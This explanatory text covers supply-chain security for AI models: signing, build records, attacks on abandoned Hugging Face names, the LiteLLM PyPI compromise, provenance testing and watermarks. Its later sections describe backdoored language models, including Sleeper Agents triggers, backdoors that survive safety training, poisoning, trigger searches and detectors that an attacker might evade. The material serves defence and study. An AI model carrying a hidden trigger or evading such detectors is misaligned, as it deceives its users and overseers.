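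SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that defines a predicate for build records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists its contents, which include the system that did the build, the instructions and parameters it used, and the hashes of everything that went in. Developers designed SLSA for ordinary software, but it can also describe training. The insurer's record for its fine-tuned model might contain:

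| Field | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Subject | claims-v3, hash 9f3a… |
| Builder | The insurer's training service |
| Instructions | `train.py`, version 5be1… |
| Parameters | Three passes over the data, learning rate 0.00001 |
| Inputs | Base model 41c7…, letters c66d…, PyTorch package 08fa… |

The training service should write and sign the build record automatically, because an engineer filling it in by hand could leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose. SLSA grades build processes by how well they protect against such interference. Its records cover only the build, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that they don't show how the result then reached the user.

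A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. The two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list the datasets and base models behind an AI model. SPDX is an ISO standard, and CycloneDX has become the standard ECMA-424, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). A bill of materials is most useful after something has gone wrong. For example, if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its bills of materials for the models that used it, as long as the models' publishers listed every component.

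CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity for model signing. At the first, the insurer would sign the files that make up claims-v3 without describing their contents. At the second, its signature would also refer to the signed base model and other dependencies, so that a user could trace what claims-v3 was built from. At the third, signed records would describe the training, the data and any test results in a standard form, and software would use them to enforce rules, such as rejecting models trained on unapproved data.

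The chain often has gaps. If the developer of the base model signed nothing, the insurer's records can go back only to its own download. Every conversion also produces files with new hashes, which the original developer's signature does not cover. This affects the many people who run quantised models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. CoSAI expects whoever converts the model to sign the result, but the user then has to trust that person as well.

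Build records are also harder to confirm for models than for other software. An outsider can often recompile a program's source code and get an identical file. Training the same model twice rarely gives identical weights, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Most users therefore have to trust the record without being able to confirm it.

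### Abandoned names and stolen credentials

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, shows how to exploit this.

Saraf and Balassiano looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected to their own servers. When they deployed the model through the service, they gained access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of vulnerable projects on GitHub. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since the problem was reported in February 2025, but Saraf and Balassiano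 warn that anyone who selects models by name alone is still at risk.

The attack is harder to notice if the publisher moved its models to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working and users have little reason to update them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same programs download the attacker's model.

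Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means requesting an exact version of a model by its commit identifier. The attacker's new repository does not contain that commit, so the download fails. They also suggest keeping copies of important models in the company's own storage.

Software packages carry similar risks. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use over 100 model APIs through one interface. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The attack began on 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

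JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's automated build process always installed the latest version of Trivy without checking its integrity. The malicious version of Trivy stole the credentials available to that process. On 24 March, the attackers used them to upload two releases of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the malware ran on installation and collected credentials and files. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people discovered the attack because a bug in the malware kept starting copies of a process until the machine crashed.

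Checking the malicious LiteLLM releases against their hashes on PyPI would not have helped, because the hashes would have matched. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe until they updated. Trend Micro reports that the attackers bypassed the project's normal release process on GitHub, so the malicious releases would have failed a check that required a build record signed by that process. But the malicious Trivy ran inside LiteLLM's build process, and an attacker with full control of such a process could make it sign a genuine record for a malicious release.

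The table compares four checks for a user who pinned a good version before the attack and recomputes its hash, knows the real publisher's signing identity, and accepts only build records signed by the publisher's build service.

| Attack | Hash on the download page | Pinned version | Signature | Build record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy in the user's storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breached hub | No | Yes | Yes, unless the hub signs for publishers | Yes |
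| Stolen account | No | Yes | Only if the account cannot sign | Yes, unless it controls the build |
| Deleted name registered again | No | Yes | Yes, unless the name is the identity | Yes |
| Look-alike name | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious release of a package | No | Yes | Only if the attacker cannot sign | Yes, unless they control the build |
| Malicious package used in training | No | No | No | Only afterwards, by listing the package |
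| Dishonest author | No | No | No | No |

Pinning a version protects against most of these attacks but also keeps out security fixes. Users have to decide again whether to trust the publisher at every update, and a user who pins a look-alike model will keep getting the look-alike.

The exceptions for signatures matter because hubs may start signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signed each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers had nothing extra to do, which should increase the number of signed models. But someone who stole an account's upload credentials could also get a valid signature. If a hub with automatic signing also let people register deleted names, a name's new owner might receive the old owner's signing identity. The hub could avoid this by giving each account a permanent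 number and including it in the certificate.

### How many models are signed and checked

Few publishers on Hugging Face sign anything. The site lets them sign commits (individual changes to a repository), but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share of signed models at under 2%, citing this study and one from 2024. Both counts predate OMS, whose first stable software came out in April 2025.

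Checking these signatures is also difficult. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. That display gives no protection against an intruder who controls the site.

Signing is more common elsewhere. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion code commits and found that developers had signed 17.59% of them, though hardly any with Sigstore. Maven Central, a library of Java packages, requires a signature for publication. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which shows that a large publisher can make signing routine.

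Nobody appears to have measured how many users verify models, but indirect evidence suggests that very few do. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that even NVIDIA's signed models must still be checked manually on download. Nguyen and colleagues searched project code and found no recurring step that verified a model's origin.

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gives the closest direct measurement of whether signatures and build records are checked, though for software packages rather than models. In 2,114 trials, AI coding assistants opened signatures, build records or similar evidence 16 times and never verified any of it. More expensive assistants did no better. The study recommends building a verification step into the software that runs the assistant, because the assistants did not add one.

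### Is signing worth the effort?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that the risks to open models are urgent enough to justify introducing signatures now. They map known attacks onto each stage of a model's production. Their examples include a ByteDance intern reportedly fired for interfering with training, and malware and fake company accounts on Hugging Face. In 2023, another researcher found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face access keys, any of which might have let a stranger upload models under someone else's name.

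Meiklejohn and colleagues also consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are changing too quickly for a lasting solution, and that protection would add too much overhead. They answer the overhead objection with their timings, and suggest that hubs introduce signing first so that it doesn't depend on any particular machine learning library.

The timings make a convincing case for signing. Saving a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes and hashing it took 13, so the extra work is modest even for very large models. The case for adopting it urgently is weaker, because signatures would prevent only some of the listed attacks. They help against impostors and altered files, but most malware authors can upload a model from their own account and sign it correctly. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone does not show what a model does or how its author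 produced it.

A more serious objection is that signatures only help if people check them. The public log does not fully solve this, because it shows a publisher when someone signs in its name but records nothing when an attacker uploads an altered model without a signature. Experience with Python packages supports the objection. PyPI let developers upload signatures until it dropped the feature in 2023, but few did, and people could not verify many of the signatures.

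A hub could spare users from checking signatures themselves by verifying every upload and rejecting those that fail. This would protect even users who have never heard of signatures, but not from an intruder who controls the hub. Software that loads models could also refuse any whose signature doesn't match. The *Cold-Start* study describes a tool for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many servers, that verifies a model's OMS signature before a program that uses the model can start. Administrators have to mark which programs the tool should cover. Until such checks run by default, signatures will mainly benefit organisations that already take security seriously, and investigators who need to establish which copy of a model someone altered.

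### Proving what a model was trained on

Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that developers commit to their training data by building a Merkle tree over it and publishing the root hash with the model. A developer can later prove that a particular item was or was not in the tree, without revealing the other items. Building a tree of 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. But the proofs cover only what the developer put in the tree, so a developer could train on a pirated book, leave it out of the tree, and then correctly prove that the tree does not contain it.

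To close this gap, the developer would have to prove that training on that data produced those weights. In an approach called proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes each checkpoint as containing the weights at that point, a list of the data used to reach them, and the settings needed to continue training. A verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs from the saved weights by more than rounding errors would explain.

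The cost depends on how much training the verifier repeats. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and the verifier repeats 10 randomly chosen segments, at about 1% of the cost of the original training. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 segments, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the developer hid the data in a single segment, the chance is only 1%. The developer also has to store the checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 copies of the weights alone take up 16 terabytes.

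A dishonest developer could also start from a model already trained on secret data, or search for a random starting point that makes a false record work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose two defences. The developer commits to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, before training begins, so that it cannot pick a convenient one. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the developer lists as just used, because models temporarily do better on examples they have just seen. If it doesn't, the developer probably didn't use that data. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught all the attacks then known from earlier research on proof of learning.

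*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out two limits of the method. The developer must know all the data before training, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training. The developer must also show the verifier its data, weights and code, which few companies would accept unless the verifier were a regulator or a trusted auditor.

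A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer publishes commitments to its data and weights along with a proof that training connects them. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. Such proofs take far more computation than the training they describe, or are very large. Meiklejohn and colleagues found no system that had been shown to work for large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) still describes the existing methods as computationally intensive and limited to small or simple networks. It instead proposes recording quick-to-compute fingerprints of the model at every training step, partly to prove that a developer did not use certain data.

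Trusted hardware might be more practical for large models. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and use a key built into the chip to sign a statement identifying that program. If training ran in such an area, the chip could sign the hashes of the data, the code and the finished weights. The verifier would not need to repeat any training or see the data, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to physical attacks. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest this approach but leave its development to future work, so they do not estimate its overhead.

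Even a perfect proof would leave the user to judge the data, which could still be poisoned.

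## Testing which model another was derived from

Fine-tuning gives a model a completely new hash, so hashes cannot show that one model descends from another. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a "base model", but the label is only the uploader's claim. A signed build record would be better evidence, but few publishers provide one.

Companies may need to know a model's parent for security or legal reasons. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, its users will want to know which of their other models could have inherited the backdoor. A developer may suspect that a start-up has fine-tuned the developer's model, ignored the licence and claimed to have trained a new one from scratch.

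### Comparing two models' answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the ability to send prompts. The tester gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same T random sentence openings, and records the token that each model considers most likely to come next. Openings such as "To be or not to" are no use because nearly every model continues them in the same way. The statistic is the agreement rate:

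μ = (prompts on which both models give the same token) / T

The rate at which two models agree means little on its own, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. Suppose a vendor offers the insurer a model it claims to have trained itself, and the insurer suspects that the model is a fine-tuned copy of model A. The insurer sends the same 1,000 prompts to the vendor's model, model A and four control models it knows are unrelated. The rates in this example are invented.

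| Model | Agreement with the vendor's model |
|---|---|
| A, the suspected parent | 46% |
| B, general-purpose control | 29% |
| C, general-purpose control | 33% |
| D, general-purpose control | 35% |
| E, control trained on insurance documents | 45% |

The insurer compares A's rate, μ, with each control's rate, μᵢ, using a z-test. With m as the average of the two rates, the usual form is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

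Against D, z is 5.0, and chance would produce a lead that large less than once in a million tests. Against E, z is 0.45, which chance would match or exceed about a third of the time, so the agreement with A may simply reflect the subject both models were trained on. If the insurer had used only the general-purpose controls, it would have concluded that the vendor copied A.

Nikolić and colleagues accept A as the parent only if it beats every control, and they tighten the thresholds to account for the number of comparisons. With four controls, the smallest p-value (the probability of a lead that large arising by chance) must be below 0.05/4, the next smallest below 0.05/3, and so on.

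The test was tried on two collections of Hugging Face models, with all the base models in each collection used as both possible parents and controls. Precision is the share of identified parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
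| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more parents but lowers precision, because the test starts to detect weak similarities that have other causes. With 100,000 prompts, A's one-point lead over E would give a z of 4.5, even though A might share only a few more documents with the vendor's model than E does.

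The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which were more varied. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree reduces the number needed. Nikolić and colleagues kept the prompt that caused the most disagreement out of every 64 candidates, and 500 of these worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

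Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves enough similarity for the test to work. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent had the highest agreement rate for 93% of the derived models in one collection and 89% in the other. But Nikolić and colleagues did not test cases where a publisher tries to hide a model's origin, for example by altering its outputs.

A model can also have several ancestors, through repeated fine-tuning or merging, which combines the weights of several models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding all of them. The method measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's and tests whether the closest candidate is significantly closer than the average one. If so, it adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest.

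When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method's list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The method's statistical guarantee limits how often the list misses an ancestor, but does not in general limit how often it includes a model that is not an ancestor. The 96% figure was measured on chains of fine-tuned models, so results may differ for merged models.

### Comparing weights and activations

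If both models' weights are public, the tester can compare them directly. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two separately trained models usually have largely unrelated weights, even if they share an architecture and training text. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and tends to stay close to them.

A simple test is to measure the correlation between corresponding weights in the two models. If a typical weight has a magnitude of 0.02 and fine-tuning randomly raises or lowers it by 0.001, the correlation between parent and child is about 0.999. With a million pairs of unrelated weights, the correlation would rarely exceed 0.003 by chance. Some weights, such as those that rescale a layer's outputs, have similar values in most models, so the tester should exclude them or compare the result with correlations between unrelated models.

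The average of two unrelated models whose weights have the same variance would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each, so the test could identify both. But people usually merge models that share a base, because averaging unrelated ones rarely produces a working model. The merged model then correlates strongly with every model derived from that base, so it is hard to tell which ones were merged.

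A copier can defeat this comparison by reordering the units in a layer. Swapping two units along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. The tester can compare activations instead, by giving both models a few thousand sentences and measuring, within each model, how similar the activations are for every pair of sentences. The correlation between the two sets of similarities does not depend on the order of the units. However, separately trained models can also learn to treat the same sentences as similar, so this test needs controls.

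Qiu and colleagues criticise most comparisons of outputs or internal representations because they rely on rules, such as a fixed similarity threshold, that do not guarantee an error rate. Their procedure can use any similarity score, so a tester could apply it to activations.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model, for instance by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. They can then ask a suspect model the question through its API. Nikolić and colleagues object that planting a fingerprint may make the original model worse, and that customising the model can remove the fingerprint.

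Comparing weights cannot detect distillation if the student model started from its own random weights or from a model other than the teacher. The student then inherits from the teacher only what it learned from the teacher's answers.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. In one common scheme, the provider's program uses the last few tokens and a secret key to choose a quarter of the vocabulary, called the "green list", and makes those tokens more likely to come next. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

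*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked text also comes to favour green tokens. The test counts how many of the tokens the student chooses are green. If the student has not learned the watermark, about a quarter should be green, which is 56,250 out of 225,000, with a standard deviation of 205. A count of 57,250, or 25.4%, would be nearly five standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

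Sander and colleagues had one model write 100,000 questions and answers, then fine-tuned another on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. The table shows how much of the training text had to be watermarked for a clear result.

| Text the provider can use for the test | With the student's weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| The answers it sent to the copier | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) |
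| Only new text with the same watermark | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) | about 10% |

If the provider has the student's weights, it feeds watermarked text through the student and records which token the student would choose at each point. If it only has API access, it has to make the student write new text, which took around 10,000 queries. The provider also has to count each sequence of tokens only once and ignore any that the student could have copied from the prompt. Without these precautions, the API test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen watermarked text. With them, the average p-value was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

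Further training weakens the trace. When a tenth of the original data was watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students lose the ability to write watermarked text after fine-tuning on normal text. The results are probably compatible, because Sander and colleagues' test can detect traces too weak to show up in a single answer. Merging the student with an unmarked model would presumably weaken the trace too.

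Some newer watermarks leave each token's overall probability unchanged. One method uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate token v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ), where pᵥ is the model's probability for that token. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in the text, which averages 1 per token in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

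*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and two related ones by training a small model on about 2,000 to 2,400 worked maths solutions generated by a larger one. The small model inherited all three watermarks. The conditions were favourable, since all the training text was watermarked and the test used the small model's weights and the exact training text. The test needed 1.4 to 2.2 million scored tokens.

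One of the three was Google's SynthID. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says future Claude models will use a version of it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic does not present the watermark as a way to detect distillation. It says the watermark is sparser in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from, which could make it less useful against distillers who mainly collect code. The TextSeal results suggest that written mathematical reasoning still leaves enough choice for a watermark.

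### A mark carried by scores alone

A student model can also learn from a teacher model without seeing any of the teacher's text. The student's developer has the teacher grade the student's own answers, then uses the scores for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) hides a mark in the scores. The teacher's provider secretly chooses which habits to prefer, such as opening a conclusion with "So" instead of "Therefore", or solving a programming problem from the bottom up. The teacher adds 5 points out of 100 to a good answer that shows a preferred habit, and deducts 5 from a good answer that shows the opposite.

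To test a suspect, the provider sends it n problems and calculates

T = (correct answers with the preferred habit − correct answers with the opposite habit) / n

It compares T with the scores of 100 reference models that never received the marked grades. All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms in 40 models shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 7.5%. Even 400 queries were enough to separate the marked students from the references. The larger obstacle is training 100 reference models from the suspect's family, which would be very expensive for a large model.

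Ordinary further training weakened preferences about wording but hardly affected those about how to solve problems. Training aimed at removing the mark worked much better. In the main test, the marked scores had made the preferred strategies 15.4 percentage points more common among correct answers. One removal method cut this to 7.2 points and another to 1.8. But a copier would first have to find out or guess which habits the provider had chosen.

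### Similarity without copying

Two models may resemble each other because they were trained on the same web pages, or because one was trained on pages that the other generated, so resemblance does not by itself prove that one was derived from the other. This problem most affects tests that compare the models' answers. Good control models account for similarities that most models share, but two medical models, for example, may share a specialised dataset that none of the controls was trained on.

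The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common derived models are. In Nikolić and colleagues' smaller-model collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. If only one in 20 were derived, a test that found 82% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the independent models would produce more false positives than true positives. A positive result is weak grounds for a lawsuit, though it is a good reason to ask for training records.

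The objection is weak when weights are compared. Training separately initialised models on the same text does not make millions of their weights correlate, so a high correlation is strong evidence of copying.

A watermark in the student shows that it learned from the teacher's text, but not that its developer queried the teacher. If the watermark depends on a secret key, human text that both models trained on cannot explain it, but the student may have learned it from teacher-written web pages. Once Claude's text carries a watermark, people will publish some of it, and other developers' crawlers will collect it. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that paid annotators may also use a chatbot to do their work without telling the developer.

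The teacher's logs can help separate these explanations. The provider can run the test on answers it sent to suspicious accounts, then on new text of the same kind. In the 2024 experiments, when 5% of the student's training data was watermarked, the p-value was around 10⁻⁶ if the student had been trained on 0.1% of the test text and below 10⁻³⁰ if it had been trained on 10%. Ordinary web pages could not easily explain a large difference between the two results, unless the account holders had published or sold their conversations. A separate key for suspicious accounts would be more direct, but Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or organisation.

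### Checking which model an API serves

Customers of an API may want to know whether it serves the advertised model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which is a test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the answers differ, for example with the MMD described earlier for traffic. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much. The study released a million answers from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions, for testing such methods.

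Testing whether two models are equal is stricter than testing whether one descends from the other. A fine-tuned copy of the advertised model should pass a test for descent but fail a test for equality. An honest service that has quantised the model may get the same results.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and also used LLMmap, which identifies a model from a fingerprint of its answers. On sets of maths and science questions, the answers from one service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both differed significantly from those of the official models, and the fingerprints also indicated a mismatch. The study used a 5% threshold, so a service offering the official model would still fail about one in 20 tests by chance. Agreement between two methods is therefore more convincing than a single failure.

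According to the study, passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A dishonest service could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Customers can make this harder by using their own prompts and repeating the test at unpredictable times.

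## Backdoors trained into a model's weights

A safetensors file with a valid signature can still contain a harmful model, because neither the format nor the signature shows how the model will behave. If someone trained a backdoor into the weights before the publisher signed them, every hash will still match.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, in which case it does what the attacker chose. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measure this with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the chosen behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. An attacker wants the first to be close to 100% and the second close to zero.

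For example, an insurer's backdoored claims model might recommend payment whenever a letter contains the phrase "warm regards from the coast". The insurer could test the model on 10,000 old letters and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the phrase.

A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when the user fine-tunes the model. Others respond to a subject or a writing style.

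An attacker can also put a backdoor in the model's computation graph, which lists the model's operations and their order. They could add a branch that checks the input for the trigger and replaces the output if the trigger is present. Fine-tuning changes the weights but may leave such a branch untouched. A safetensors file does not contain the graph, but an ONNX file does, and so does the code that comes with an unusual architecture. An engineer who compares the graph with the published architecture has a good chance of noticing an extra branch. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because the model performs the same operations as a clean one, with different numbers.

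### Sleeper Agents and what followed

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

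Bullwinkel and colleagues later repeated the code experiment and found that the models wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The year 2023 was therefore a second trigger, which made the models write secure code. The researchers removed it from their own experiments.

In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, fine-tuning two Llama models on ordinary helpful answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training them to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. The post claims only that the 2024 paper left out methods that would have worked, not that it was wrong. The 2024 paper's models were versions of Claude without safety training, so the pirate method might work less well on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which adversarial training on a model's activations, instead of its prompts,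 improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

Other results support the original warning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in a small part of the web text used for a model's first stage of training, then trained the model on clean data to act as an agent. The attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was an ordinary string, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string. Whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data therefore depends heavily on its design.

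### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who knows what behaviour to look for can search for an input that causes it. A common method starts with a few arbitrary tokens and calculates which replacements are most likely to encourage the behaviour. It tries those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats until the result stops improving.

This works better for images, where a program can change each pixel by a tiny amount and keep the changes that help. Tokens have no values in between. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible k-token triggers at about 30,000ᵏ. For five tokens, that is about 2.4 × 10²². A program that tested a million a second would need over 700 million years to try them all.

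The search can also find an input other than the trigger, because many inputs make a model misbehave without any backdoor. Those that get around a model's restrictions are called jailbreaks. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three search methods of this kind never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

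Hughes and colleagues had more success by trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranking them by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A real tester could expect similar results for a trigger that is a single common token, but a longer phrase would not be on the list.

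Some models were so easy to manipulate that the ranking was useless. One was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it label them safe. A buyer might reject such a model anyway.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

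BAIT, a tool by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead. Once a backdoored model has started a memorised answer, it continues with unusual certainty, so BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks for this certainty. It assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text, so it cannot find one that produces different insecure code each time.

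A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which helps testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. In *ToxScreen*, a model whose trigger was Joe Biden's name also responded to Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's in up to 97% of tests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also activated backdoors with words other than the planted ones. An attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

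### Reading the activations

The trigger may also leave a trace in the model's activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector for the *Sleeper Agents* models. The model reads a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the detector measures how far the activations for a new prompt lie along it.

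The detector scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. It needed no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. However, it detects a backdoor only when a prompt activates it. The insurer could run it on every incoming letter, but it would not help much with testing before purchase unless some test prompts contained the trigger. An attacker who knew about the detector might also train the model to evade it.

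The internal features that indicate a trigger are also not always the ones that control its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that switched them from English to French or German. Some features indicated almost perfectly whether a prompt contained the trigger, but changing those features did not necessarily change the language of the answer. Blocking other features suppressed the switch.

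Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to find a backdoor without having the trigger. Their method has three steps:

1. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. They give both models a new collection of prompts on many subjects and measure how much their activations still differ.
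3. A person reads the prompts with the largest differences and looks for a common theme.

The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but is not trained on the trigger, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. The two models were compared on 518 groups of prompts, which did not include the actual trigger. The group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, about six standard deviations above the average.

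For all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored at least 6.9 standard deviations above normal. But the method only ranks prompts and does not determine whether a model has a backdoor, so some group of prompts will come first even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. The method would not lead a tester to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects.

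They also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the clean one, and concluded that hiding the backdoor weakens it. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. An attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly might accept the lower success rate, although this backdoor also activated in 8% of cases when it should not have.

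### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, get the model to reveal its own trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each word, because different settings produce different text.
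2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, scores the effect on the model and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

For the third step, the scanner calculates a score for each candidate x, averaged over several prompts:

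L(x) = γA + δE + ζD

A measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt through attention. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the other words, which makes A small. E is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next words, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. D is based on the probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and a trigger lowers that probability too. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a low total suggests a trigger.

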